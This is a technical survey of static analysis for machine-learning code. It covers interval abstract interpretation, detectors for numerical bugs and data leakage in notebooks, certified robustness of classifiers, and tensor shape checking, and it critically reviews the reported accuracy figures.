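# Static analysis of machine-learning software and certified training of neural networks

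## How a program or a network can be checked without trying every input

Static analysis is the examination of a computer program without running it. Compilers do a little of it when they warn about an unused variable, and the most ambitious specialised tools prove that a given kind of failure cannot happen on any input. In machine learning, static analysis is applied both to ordinary software and to trained neural networks. The software prepares data, builds a network and trains it, and a mistake there can crash a run after days of computation or spoil its result unnoticed. For a trained network, the aim is to prove that its answer stays the same under every small change to an input. Such a proof is seldom possible for networks trained in the usual way, unless the changes are too small to be of interest. Certified training fits a network in a way that makes the proof possible, usually with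 some loss of accuracy.

Checking software and certifying networks look like separate trades, but both rest on computing with sets of possible values instead of single values.

### Testing, and what it cannot settle

The usual way to check a program is to run it on some inputs and examine the outputs. *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024) restates computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's classic objection that tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that none are left. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. A single bad run refutes it, but proving it by testing requires trying every possible run, as Urban (2025) explains in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*. Even a function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need almost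 six centuries to try them all.

Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, puts one run in place of all these. The analyser runs the program on a description of a whole set of values, and each operation turns a description of its possible inputs into a description of its possible outputs. The simplest description is an interval, that is, a lower and an upper bound. The rules are short:

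- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- f([a, b]) = [f(a), f(b)] for any function f that never decreases, such as the exponential or the logarithm

Each rule may return an interval that is wider than necessary, but it never leaves out a possible value. When the rules are applied in sequence, the final interval therefore contains every value the program could produce, and perhaps some that it could not. Loops that may run any number of times also require widening, which chooses a bound certain to be wide enough instead of following the loop one iteration at a time.

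An analysis is sound if it never misses a possible behaviour within its stated assumptions. A false alarm is a warning about something that cannot occur or is not a fault, while a missed fault is a real fault that draws no warning. (The literature also uses "false positive" and "false negative", as in *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018).) A sound analyser reports every fault it is designed to find, but raises false alarms as a result. This guarantee applies to the method in theory. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) cautions that people usually write the soundness proofs by hand, so the proofs can contain errors, and that the tools can contain bugs.

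No analyser can be automatic, sound and free of false alarms on all programs. Suppose a program P contains no division, and we append one line that divides by zero. The new program fails exactly when P finishes. A perfect detector of division by zero would therefore decide, for every such P, whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in general. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

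The theorem applies to programs in general, so some restricted classes of programs can still be checked automatically. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives examples of deliberately restricted languages in which a tool can always determine whether a program finishes, including one rich enough for writing device drivers. Most neural networks also avoid the problem, since they perform a fixed number of operations and stop. For ordinary code, the designer of an analyser has to compromise. According to *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024), tools for mission-critical work usually put catching every error first, whereas everyday bug finders keep false alarms few so that developers go on reading their output. False alarms are a problem in mission-critical work too. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* estimates that a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on a few hundred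 thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof. Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues write in *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, the report of a seminar held in October 2025, that sound analysis has become indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems, but much of industry still relies on shallow checks of the program's text.

### Two small calculations

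Suppose a program computes log(p), where p is a probability in [0, 1]. The logarithm never decreases, so the output interval runs from log(0) to log(1), which is [−∞, 0]. The analyser gives a warning because the result could be minus infinity. If the programmer writes log(p + 0.000001) instead, the argument lies in [0.000001, 1.000001] and the output stays above −13.9, so the analyser correctly gives no warning.

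Whether the first warning was a false alarm depends on where p comes from. In network code it often comes from softmax, and then the warning is correct because p can be 0 when the program runs. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Mathematically, the result is never zero, but computers store numbers with limited precision. When one score is somewhat more than 100 below another, its probability is too small for the common 32-bit format and becomes exactly 0.

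For the second calculation, let x lie in [0, 1] and let the code compute 1/(x − x + 0.5), which always equals 2. Interval arithmetic first applies the subtraction rule, which puts x − x in [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. Adding 0.5 gives [−0.5, 1.5] for the denominator. That interval contains zero, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. Each step is correct, but the subtraction rule treats the two intervals as independent even though both stand for the same x.

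This loss of correlations is the main weakness of intervals. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, notes that intervals cannot prove safety in general even when the property to prove is itself an interval. The denominator above, for example, is at least 0.1, but interval arithmetic cannot establish this. There are two remedies, both of which require more computation. The analyser can keep x as a symbol, simplify x − x to 0, and only then use intervals. Or it can split the input range into pieces. If x is confined to a third of [0, 1], the difference x − x lies within a third of zero and the denominator stays between 1/6 and 5/6, so analysing the three pieces separately proves the bound.

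### Numerical faults in network code

The code of a neural network describes a computation graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix product or a logarithm, and tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions) pass from node to node. A numerical fault is a node that can receive a value for which its operation returns INF (infinity) or NaN ("not a number"). Either result can spread through later operations and make the run useless. Taking the logarithm of a softmax output is one such fault found in real projects.

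Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures*, set out to find such nodes before training, when the network's weights do not yet exist. Their tool, DEBAR, gives an interval to each input and each group of weights, passes the intervals through the graph, and looks at what arrives at the exponentials, logarithms, divisions and square roots. Their running example comes from real code that builds rectangles. Each rectangle has a centre c in [−1, 1] and an offset o in [0, 2] along each axis; its corners lie at c − o and c + o, and the program takes the reciprocal of the area. The width is (c + o) − (c − o) = 2o, which lies in [0, 4]. Plain intervals lose the fact that both corners share one centre and give [−2, 6]. The alarm is justified here, because an offset of zero does produce a rectangle without area. But let the offsets lie in [1, 2], so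 that every area is at least 4, and the interval rules still give [0, 36] for the area and still raise an alarm. (Zhang and colleagues print [−18, 36] for this case, which looks like a slip; the alarm is false either way.)

DEBAR avoids the error by recording linear equations between tensors, so that c cancels. To describe a tensor with millions of entries, it starts with one interval for the whole tensor and splits it only where the program treats parts of the tensor differently. Keeping a single interval would be fast but imprecise, because it would combine the ranges of unrelated parts. A variant with one interval per entry is precise but slow, and it exceeded its 30-minute limit on 33 of the 57 networks in the study. DEBAR took no more than three minutes on any of them.

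DEBAR found all the known faults in nine networks and raised no false alarms. On 48 larger networks from a public collection of TensorFlow research code, it gave 529 warnings, of which 299 were correct and 230 were false. Of the false alarms, 116 arose where an operation selects entries by an index whose value the analyser cannot determine, and another 50 came from loops. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.0 per cent, against 80.6 per cent for a version without the linear equations. However, that figure counts every safe operation that drew no warning as a success, and the great majority of operations are safe. About 57 per cent of the warnings on the 48 larger networks were correct, and 202 of those 299 correct warnings came from a single network.

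Zhang and colleagues also state that DEBAR misses no faults by design, but this claim depends on its assumptions. In *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested DEBAR on 63 real networks with 79 known faults, and it detected 48. The rest were in PyTorch programs, which DEBAR cannot process because their graphs are built only as the program runs. Li and colleagues' own tool, RANUM, can process these programs and found all 79 faults. It keeps one interval per entry wherever a value controls the program's flow or serves as an index, and uses coarse intervals elsewhere. Every network in the benchmark contains a fault, so the results provide evidence about missed faults but little about false alarms.

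RANUM also tries to show that a warning is real. In one example the inputs, weights and biases all lie in [−10, 10], so the scores lie in [−210, 210]. Softmax turns these into the range [0, 1], which includes 0, so RANUM flags the logarithm that follows. It then searches for values that trigger the failure, and finds weights and an input for which the two scores are 100.9 and −100.9. The smaller probability is about 10⁻⁸⁸, which the 32-bit format cannot hold, so the program takes the logarithm of 0. Finally, RANUM looks for a training example that would produce those weights in one step, because a failure would prove little if training could never reach the weights that cause it. Across the benchmark, all these steps succeeded in about 93 per cent of runs.

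Finally, RANUM proposes a repair that clips some value to a safe range. Li and colleagues compared these proposals with what developers had done and judged RANUM's equal or better in 37 of the 40 cases that needed a repair. In two of the other three, the developers had added 10⁻⁶ to the argument of a logarithm, as in the first calculation above. This works better than clipping, which cuts off the gradient that training uses to adjust the weights. In 13 further cases, no repair was needed in practice. For instance, a divisor might come from a random draw and almost never land close enough to zero to cause an error.

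Much of the later work has gone back to running the code. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer, a program that generates inputs in search of failures, guided by small learned models of when each risky function breaks. It found 13 bugs in 15 real projects, compared with 3 for RANUM's test generator. Some of the failures produced a wrong number rather than NaN. PyTorch's cosine similarity, for example, returned 0.840 where the correct value was 0.910. Another project, a tumour detector, missed visible tumours, though this could also be called a training flaw, since the fix was to choose different starting weights. An analyser that looks only for INF and NaN misses such silent faults, which are common. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug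 Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues, 2025) examined 397 numerical bugs in programs for graphics processors. Of these, 45 per cent produced wrong results and about as many produced error messages.

The tool in *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (Chen, 2026) also works at run time. It repeats operations with randomly varied rounding and estimates how many digits of each result can be trusted. Neither approach proves that a fault is absent. *Static Vulnerability Analysis of Neural Network Computational Graphs* (2026) presents a static successor, CGVulnScan, but the paper is a four-page preprint and relying heavily on it would be rash.

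### The same question about a classifier

A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as an image, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Attack programs use the network's gradients to find alterations that cause such mistakes.

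Any claim that a classifier resists these attacks has to include the size of the largest change it covers. This limit is called the perturbation radius, written ε, and here it applies per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 allows each stored value to move up or down by as much as eight of its 256 levels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values, each with up to 17 possible settings, so there are up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images within this radius of a single photograph, and testing can only sample them.

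The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for a rival class. If the margin over every rival stays above zero throughout the region, no adversarial example exists there. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, write the general problem as N(X) ⊆ ψ, meaning that every output the network N can produce from the set X of allowed inputs must belong to the set ψ of permitted outputs. The logarithm problem had this form, with X as the interval [0, 1] and minus infinity as the bad outcome. Here, X is the set of images within ε, and the bad outcome is a margin of zero or less. In both cases, the analyser computes a set certain to contain every possible output and checks whether it includes a bad one.

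Interval analysis can raise false alarms about networks too. Suppose a toy classifier with one input x gives the correct class a score of 3x and its rival a score of 2x. If x can vary by ε = 0.2 around 0.5, it lies in [0.3, 0.7], the scores lie in [0.9, 2.1] and [0.6, 1.4], and the subtraction rule puts the margin in [−0.5, 1.5]. The same interval caused the false alarm about 1/(x − x + 0.5), for the same reason. The true margin is 3x − 2x = x, which never falls below 0.3. A failed proof may therefore mean only that the bounds were loose, not that an adversarial example exists.

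Tighter analyses keep relations between values, much as DEBAR does. DeepPoly, one of the most widely used, bounds each neuron from above and below by linear expressions in earlier neurons, then substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Operations that are not linear are harder to handle, above all ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input z lies in [−1, 1], the analyser can use the straight line (z + 1)/2 as an upper bound, which is sound but loses some precision at every such neuron. All this takes memory and time. Singh and colleagues' system, Scepter, does the work that depends only on the network's layout in advance, and it runs DeepPoly on a network with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any rival implementation of DeepPoly completed in their comparison had about 968,000. Even a completed analysis may fail to prove the property,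 because its bounds may be too loose. Plain intervals are cruder but still useful, because they take little enough computation to be used at every step of training.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a trained network. An incomplete verifier, such as a single pass of interval analysis or DeepPoly, may finish without a decision, while a complete one always decides given enough time. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the network is a finite calculation. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once all these choices are fixed, a network built from ReLUs and weighted sums becomes linear and easy to check. With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations, so complete verifiers split the problem into cases and use bounds to discard whole groups of them, which is called branch and bound. On large networks, they often run out of time before reaching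 a decision.

Researchers therefore measure a classifier in three ways. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change within the radius alters the answer. If a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, 600 of those withstand the attacks, and a verifier proves 500 robust, the three figures are 80, 60 and 50 per cent. The share of images on which the network is robust lies between the last two. Nobody knows whether it is robust on the 100 images that withstood the attacks but were not proved. A stronger attack might break some of them, and a tighter analysis might prove others.

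## Finding data leakage and misused models in data-science notebooks

Data leakage occurs when information from the test inputs reaches the training process. The measured accuracy is then too high, and the model does worse in use than its developers expected. Leakage arises easily in notebooks, where data scientists do much of their exploratory work. A notebook, usually in the Jupyter format, consists of code cells that its author can run one at a time and in any order, while the variables stay in memory between cells.

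### A scaler in the wrong place

Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, adapt a typical case from a real notebook. It trains a model to predict loan approvals. Condensed, with shorter names, it reads:

```
1  table = read_csv("credit.csv")
2  X = table[["Age", "Amount"]];  y = table["Approved"]
3  X = MinMaxScaler().fit_transform(X)
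4  X_tr, X_te, y_tr, y_te = train_test_split(X, y)
5  model = LogisticRegression().fit(X_tr, y_tr)
6  accuracy_score(y_te, model.predict(X_te))
```

Lines 1 and 2 load the table and separate the inputs from the answers. Line 4 divides the rows into a training part and a test part. Line 5 trains the model on the training part, and line 6 measures its accuracy on the test part.

The mistake is in line 3, where the scaler uses each column's smallest and largest values to rescale it to run from 0 to 1 before the rows are split into training and test parts. Suppose the training loans run from 1,000 to 46,000 and the test loans include one for 91,000. The scaler turns 46,000 into 0.5, but would have turned it into 1 if fitted on the training rows alone. Line 5 therefore trains on numbers that depend on a test row. The remedy is to split first, fit the scaler on the training rows, and apply the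 same minimum and maximum to the test rows.

The notebook runs without crashing because every call is valid. Each function receives a table of the right kind and returns another, and Python doesn't track which rows influenced which.

The damage here is probably slight, since rescaling a column rarely changes what a logistic regression can learn. Other steps do more harm. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) generate 200 rows of random numbers in 10,000 columns and give each row one of two labels at random. No model can beat 50 per cent accuracy on such data. But if the code picks the 25 columns that best match the labels across all 200 rows before splitting the table into training and test rows, the reported accuracy is 76 per cent. Some columns match the labels by chance, and selecting on all the rows favours those that also match in the test rows.

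### Following rows through the code

Yang and colleagues built a static analysis for three kinds of leakage:

- Overlap leakage occurs when test rows, or rows made from them, turn up in the training data. One common cause is a function that invents extra examples of a rare class by blending existing rows. If it runs before the split, blends of test rows end up in training.
- Multi-test leakage occurs when a developer scores several models on the same test rows and keeps the best. Those rows have then helped to choose the model, and no untouched rows remain for a final test.
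- Preprocessing leakage is the scaler's fault: a step computes something from all the rows, and the result flows into the training data.

The analysis traces each table through assignments and function calls and labels every step by what it does to rows. The first label marks harmless steps that treat each row separately, such as filling a gap with a fixed value. The second marks suspect steps that combine rows, such as computing a mean or fitting a scaler. The third marks steps that duplicate rows. The labels come from a hand-made catalogue of functions in common Python libraries such as pandas, which handles tables, and scikit-learn, which supplies standard learning algorithms. The tool reports preprocessing leakage if the training data depends on a step that combined rows and took input related to the test data. Line 3 of the credit notebook is such a step.

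The tool decides which tables are related partly by guesswork. When two tables come from the same parent, it assumes that the programmer split the parent properly, unless one table was clearly derived from the whole parent or the parent contains duplicated rows. The tool must also distinguish test data from validation data, which developers use to choose between models. Both pass through the same `predict` function, so the tool treats data used once for evaluation as test data and data used repeatedly as validation data. If a notebook has only validation data, the tool reports multi-test leakage.

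To measure accuracy, Yang and colleagues labelled 100 notebooks by hand, and later corrected their initial labels in seven of them. The tool could process 94 of the notebooks. It gave 41 warnings, of which 40 were right, and missed 19 of the 59 real leaks. Its precision (the share of warnings that are correct) was therefore 97.6 per cent, and its recall (the share of real leaks found) was 67.8 per cent. Libraries missing from the catalogue caused six of the misses. The paper also reports an accuracy of 92.9 per cent, but this figure, like DEBAR's, includes as correct every case where there was no fault and no warning.

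Yang and colleagues then ran the tool on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub. It reported at least one kind of leakage in 29.6 per cent of them: multi-test leakage in 18.5 per cent, preprocessing leakage in 12.3 and overlap leakage in 6.5. The overall rate was highest in student assignments, at 33 per cent, and was 16 per cent in tutorials. In notebooks from two data-science contests on Kaggle, the rate of preprocessing leakage was above 55 per cent. Competitors often join the organisers' training and test tables before processing them, and the contest format arguably rewards this. These leaks are hard to spot by eye, with an average of 293 lines of code between the step that combines the rows and the training call.

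The largest of these numbers is also the least reliable. A notebook that compares five models on one test set may belong to a project that keeps its real test data elsewhere, in which case the multi-test warning is false. The analysis can also miss repeated testing, because someone may edit and rerun a single cell twenty times and save a notebook that shows only one evaluation. Yang and colleagues tried some of the notebooks and often found only marginal differences in accuracy. They had also heard of research teams at large technology companies that accidentally evaluated models on their own training data, which makes the result worthless. The 29.6 per cent is the share of notebooks that seem to break a rule. Nobody has measured how many of them report a badly wrong accuracy.

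### Trying to prove that nothing leaks

If a tool built on such guesses reports no leakage, that proves little. Urban and colleagues want such a report to be a proof, which requires an exact definition. They define a notebook as free of leakage if changing any single row of the input may change the training data or the test data, but never both.

They illustrate it with a table of four rows and one column, whose values are all 3 or 9. The first two rows are for training and the last two for testing. If the values are 9, 9, 9, 3, scaling the whole column gives 1, 1, 1, 0, so the training part is 1, 1. If the last row, a test row, is changed to 9, all four values are equal, so the scaled column becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and the training part becomes 0, 0. If the program splits first and scales each half separately, the training part is 0, 0 in both cases.

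However, the definition is stricter than good practice. The usual remedy scales the test rows using the training rows' minimum and maximum, so a change to a training row can alter both halves. Under the definition, this is leakage, even though no test information reaches the model. The program that passes scales each half by its own minimum and maximum, which is also flawed because the same loan can become 0.5 in one half and 0.8 in the other.

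The analysis is a form of abstract interpretation and runs inside NBLyzer, a static analyser for notebooks. It describes each table by its source file, a set of column names, an interval of row numbers, and a flag that is set when a function has mixed information across rows. Suppose the file has 1,000 rows, and a clean split gives one part the interval [0, 249] and the other [250, 999]. The intervals do not overlap and neither flag is set, so the analyser can prove that the two parts are independent. In the credit notebook, line 3 sets the flag before the split. Selecting rows then no longer narrows the interval, because each row carries information from all the others. Both parts may depend on every row, so the analyser cannot prove independence and gives a warning.

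Row intervals also catch a mistake that Yang and colleagues ignored because they considered it very rare. In one Kaggle notebook, the programmer used the rows up to and including position `split` for training and the rows from `split` onwards for testing, so the two sets share a row. Urban and colleagues analysed 2,111 Kaggle notebooks and found leaks from overlapping data in 11 and leaks from mixing functions in 5. Some of the overlaps arise only if the user skips the cell that splits the data. NBLyzer can find these because it checks different orders of running the cells. It gave 25 correct warnings and 2 false ones, counting each order separately. Both false warnings came from `fit_transform`, a function name that scalers share with encoders, which turn words into numbers and are harmless.

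This rate is far below the 55 per cent that Yang and colleagues reported for Kaggle. Part of the gap must come from the samples, since Yang and colleagues picked two contests that require a lot of preprocessing and did not confirm their warnings one by one. NBLyzer's configuration probably contributed too, because it followed at most five cells in a row. The credit example needs five cells to get from loading the file to measuring accuracy, and the average notebook in the collection has 24. Urban and colleagues did not count missed leaks, so it is unclear how much this limit affected the result.

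The proof covers only a small model language and depends on a correct list of the functions that mix rows. The working tool does not handle two names for one table, which occurred in 0.5 per cent of the notebooks, or code that the program generates as it runs, which occurred in none. Neither tool covers leaks that depend on what the data means, which do not show in the path of the rows through the code. For example, a hospital table might contain a column that staff fill in only after the diagnosis, which gives the answer away (target leakage), or the same patient might appear in both the training and test data under different row numbers (group leakage).

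### When the fault depends on the data

Some faults can be detected only by examining the data as well as the code. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (Meijer, Sandahl and Varró, 2026) gives the example of a support vector machine, a type of classifier that, in the version used there, compares data points by distance. If one column has values in the tens and another in the tens of thousands, the second swamps the first. The paper's example script loads a file and trains on two of its columns. The same script is correct if the file's values are already on a common scale and faulty if they are not.

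They treat the requirement as an API contract, which is a rule about how to call one of the functions that a library offers to programmers. Under this contract, when a program trains a support vector machine of this type, the overall magnitudes of the columns may differ by a factor of at most ten.

*Are We Lost in the Woods?* (Meijer, Ohl and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for random forests, classifiers in which many decision trees vote on the answer. The paper's tool, dille, has 46 contracts for 11 kinds of fault. It first rewrites the script as a plain sequence of assignments, copying in the bodies of functions and unrolling loops over fixed lists. Each assignment then becomes a step in a graph, with an arrow to every later step that uses its output. When dille reaches a call that has a contract, such as `fit` or `predict`, it follows the arrows backwards to find where the data came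 from and what happened to it on the way.

One contract forbids strongly correlated columns, which make the trees too similar and obscure the importance of each column. To check it, dille computes the correlations from the file and tracks how each step affects them. Dropping a column removes its correlations, and dille assumes that a random split leaves the rest unchanged. These rules are analogous to the interval rules for numbers, but dille is not sound because they are only approximations, and a random split slightly changes the correlations.

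dille needs only summary statistics, so the owner of a confidential table can compute the summary and share nothing else. In the evaluation, the summary was enough to produce 591 of the 595 warnings that dille gave with the full data. With no data at all, 486 warnings remained, but 435 of them were about missing random seeds. The summary must cover the whole table. The earlier version of dille computed statistics from a sample, and two of its seven data warnings were false because the sample contained no missing values.

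The paper's main example concerns the order of steps in a real notebook that predicts whether customers will respond to an insurance offer. One column, "Damage", contains Yes or No. Random forests in scikit-learn need numbers, so the notebook fits a label encoder, which assigns a number to each word. It then loads a separate validation file and fits the encoder again instead of reusing it. According to Meijer and colleagues, the encoder numbers the words in order of appearance, so Yes can be 1 in training and 0 in validation. The contract on `predict` compares the two paths through the graph and finds a second fitting where there should be only a `transform`.

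The explanation is not quite right. The scikit-learn encoder sorts the words before numbering them, so two files that both contain Yes and No get the same codes. The codes can differ when the files contain different words. If the training file has blue, green and red, coded 0, 1 and 2, and the validation file has only green and red, then green becomes 0 in the validation file and the model treats it as blue. The contract is good, but the notebook that illustrates it may have worked correctly.

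### Is every breach a fault?

Meijer and colleagues ran dille on Kaggle notebooks that use random forests. It gave at least one warning for 59 per cent of the 451 notebooks it could analyse together with their data. But 435 of the 595 warnings were about a missing random seed. Training a forest involves random choices, and without a fixed seed two runs give slightly different models.

There is a case for calling this a fault. Nobody can reproduce the result exactly, and a developer who compares two versions of a model may be looking at luck. But the model without a seed is no worse than the one with it, and fixing the seed hides the variation without removing it. Someone who trains ten times with different seeds learns more than someone who always uses 42. Meijer and colleagues define a silent semantic fault as a misuse that could push an algorithm's performance outside specified limits without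 a crash, and it is hard to see how a missing seed meets that definition. They concede that the need for a seed depends on context, and they also give figures without these warnings: 18 per cent of the notebooks with data, and 10 per cent of a larger set of 5,563 that dille checked without data. (The abstract says 12 to 18 per cent, but the counts support 10 to 18.)

Other contracts raise similar doubts. Very large forests waste computing time but predict no worse. A mismatch in the number of rows usually stops the program, so this fault is usually not silent. Of the 109 faults that depended on data, 74 were warnings that the trees train on overlapping samples. The machine-learning expert who helped to check the warnings marked five as uncertain because the kind of fault was unfamiliar, and overlapping samples were among them. Without the warnings about seeds and the 74 about overlapping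 samples, only 86 of the 595 warnings are left.

The stated precision of 91 per cent comes from a check of 37 warnings, up to five of each kind. The two reviewers reached a definite verdict on 31 and judged 29 of them correct, which is closer to 94 per cent. The sample is very small and gives rare and common kinds similar weight. Both incorrect warnings were for unequal preprocessing, the label-encoder fault, where only about 60 per cent of the checked warnings were right. In the larger set, the contract for that fault produced 472 of the 902 warnings that did not concern seeds. Meijer and colleagues call their estimate of 10 per cent a lower bound because dille surely misses some faults, but false alarms on this scale push the estimate up, so it could be too high.

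Structural faults are still the most worth finding, since the expert rated their relevance at 4.9 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for faulty settings such as a missing random seed.

### Types for columns

Pyra, another tool from 2026, defines faults more narrowly. In *Pyra*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues classify 5 of its 16 kinds of warning, including data leakage, as problems and the other 11, including a missing seed, as suggestions.

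Pyra works like a physicist's unit check, where a length divided by a time must be a speed. It gives each variable one of 56 abstract types, which record what sort of data it holds and how the program produced it. For instance, dividing one column by another yields a column of ratios. If the program then takes the ordinary average of that column, Pyra suggests the geometric mean instead. For speed-ups of 2 and 0.5 on two tasks, the ordinary average is 1.25, which looks like a gain, but the geometric mean is 1. If a variable has different types on two branches of a program, Pyra uses a more general type that covers both. This is abstract interpretation again, with types in place of intervals. The types also distinguish scalers from encoders, which NBLyzer did not do when it gave its two false alarms. Like dille, Pyra can read the data file to find out, for example, which columns contain categories.

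Pyra labels each warning "plausible" when the types give good evidence of a problem, or "potential" when it has too little information to rule one out. Dolcetti and colleagues checked 100 notebooks by hand and found 184 issues. With both kinds of warning on, Pyra found 90 per cent of these issues, but only 60 per cent of its warnings were correct. The plausible warnings alone covered 67 per cent of the issues, and 95 per cent of them were correct.

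Missing seeds inflate these numbers too, because they account for 116 of the 184 issues and a simple text search finds them. Of the other 68 issues, the plausible warnings caught 13, or 19 per cent. Adding the potential warnings raises that to 79 per cent but produces two false alarms, mostly about charts, for every correct warning. Results were better for leakage, with 10 of 16 cases found and no false alarms at the plausible level. The missed cases included programs that scaled data with a hand-written formula instead of a library function, and time-series errors that only someone who knew the data would notice.

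Another weakness of Pyra is its limited coverage. Even after Dolcetti and colleagues excluded notebooks that define their own functions or classes, Pyra could process only 52 per cent of the remaining 4,375. Pyra also assumes that cells run from top to bottom.

### Using the notebook's memory

Unlike a script, a half-run notebook holds the actual values of its variables. *CRANE-LLM* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) uses them to predict whether the next cell will crash. It extracts a summary of the variables that cell mentions, such as the size of a table, the number of classes in a dataset, or the number of columns a model expects. It puts this summary and the code of the cells run so far into the prompt of a large language model, which returns a verdict and an explanation.

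In one test case, a notebook had trained a random forest on 58 columns and was about to apply it to a table with 53. Both tables came from files, so the code did not show how many columns they had. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted no crash when given only the code, but predicted one when it also had the summary. Many such failures are tensor shape mismatches, and specialised static checkers exist for these too.

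A crash is more disruptive in a notebook than in a script. If a cell fails halfway through, the lines before the failure have already changed the variables in memory, so it is safest to restart and run everything again. Predicting whether a cell will crash takes a second or two, whereas in one notebook, training ran for 82 seconds before the cell failed, even with the data cut down for the benchmark.

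Wang and colleagues tested three models on 111 Kaggle notebooks that crash and on repaired versions of them. A prediction of a crash counted as correct only if the model also explained the crash correctly. The run-time summary raised accuracy from 69 to 77 per cent for GPT-5, from 63 to 73 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder, and from 58 to 65 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When only the verdict counted, the gains were smaller, and only Qwen's was statistically significant. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores will be more out of date than the finding that the summary helps.

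This approach applies more broadly than dille because nobody had to write contracts. The models already contain much knowledge about the libraries, and adding the official documentation to the prompt did not improve the predictions. The summary even helped with charting libraries for which Wang and colleagues had written no special support. But the predictions are not guaranteed to be right, whether they report a crash or not. With the summary, GPT-5 missed 23 of the 111 crashes and raised a false alarm on 20 of the 111 repaired notebooks. In everyday use, where far fewer than half of all cells crash, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings. The test notebooks are also public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

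*CRANE-LLM* also addresses a different problem from the leakage detectors. It predicts crashes, and the credit notebook runs to the end without one.

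## Checking tensor shapes and distributed training plans before a run

Suppose a programmer takes a network built for grey-scale images of handwritten digits and gives it colour images instead:

```
1  images = load_batch()          # 64 colour images, 28 by 28 pixels
2  x = images.flatten(1)
3  h = nn.Linear(784, 128)(x)
```

Line 1 produces a tensor of shape (64, 3, 28, 28). A tensor's shape lists its size along each dimension, here 64 images, 3 colour channels, 28 rows and 28 columns. Line 2 keeps the first dimension and flattens the rest into one, which gives 3 × 28 × 28 = 2,352 numbers per image. Line 3 applies a layer that turns 784 numbers per image into 128. The program crashes at this line because the layer's input size is that of a grey-scale image, which has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels.

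An analyser can find this out without loading an image. It needs the shape of the input and one rule for each operation:

- `flatten(1)` turns (B, 3, 28, 28) into (B, 3 × 28 × 28), which is (B, 2352)
- `nn.Linear(784, 128)` accepts any shape that ends in 784, and replaces the 784 with 128

The shape (B, 2352) does not end in 784, so line 3 fails for every batch size B. This check is also abstract interpretation, in which a shape represents all the tensors that have it.

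A small change makes the fault harder to notice. If line 2 were `images.reshape(-1, 784)`, where −1 makes PyTorch calculate that dimension's size, line 3 would run. The 64 × 2,352 numbers would fill 192 rows of 784, and the network would process each colour channel as a separate image. A training run would probably crash later because there would be 192 outputs for 64 labels, but a program that only makes predictions might never crash.

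Estimates of how common shape faults are depend heavily on the sample. *CheckedShapes*, by Pock, Taruno and Xu, cites a survey in which shape faults made up 45 per cent of the bugs in code for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Lagouvardos, Dolby and colleagues (2020) tested their analysis in *Static Analysis of Shape in TensorFlow Programs* on a collection where shape faults made up 14 of the 76 bugs, or 18 per cent.

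### Following shapes through a whole program

In a real program, unlike in a three-line example, the faulty reshape may sit in a function that the programmer passes to the library, which calls it much later with data from somewhere else. *Ariadne* (Dolby, Shinnar and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem by extending WALA, a framework for analysing Java and JavaScript programs, to Python. The tool has to work out which functions call which, and which variables may refer to the same object. It also needs hand-written models of TensorFlow, because the library's source code is usually not available during the analysis.

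Ariadne, a static analyser, can attach names to tensor dimensions. For example, a programmer can declare that each image of a digit is stored as a row of y(28) × x(28) numbers, or 784 in total. When the code reshapes the rows to 28 by 28 by 1, Ariadne can confirm that the total is still 784 and that the new dimensions match the named ones. A reshape to 14 by 56 would also keep the total, but it would scramble the image, and its dimensions would not match the named ones.

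Dolby and colleagues had only early results. Two years later, Lagouvardos and colleagues built Pythia, which reuses WALA's translation of Python and adds several hundred rules about how TensorFlow operations change shapes. Pythia analyses a helper function separately for each place that calls it. Programmers often wrap a convolution (an operation that slides a small filter over an image) in their own function and call it for several layers, so an analyser that merged the calls would mix up the shapes of different layers and raise false alarms.

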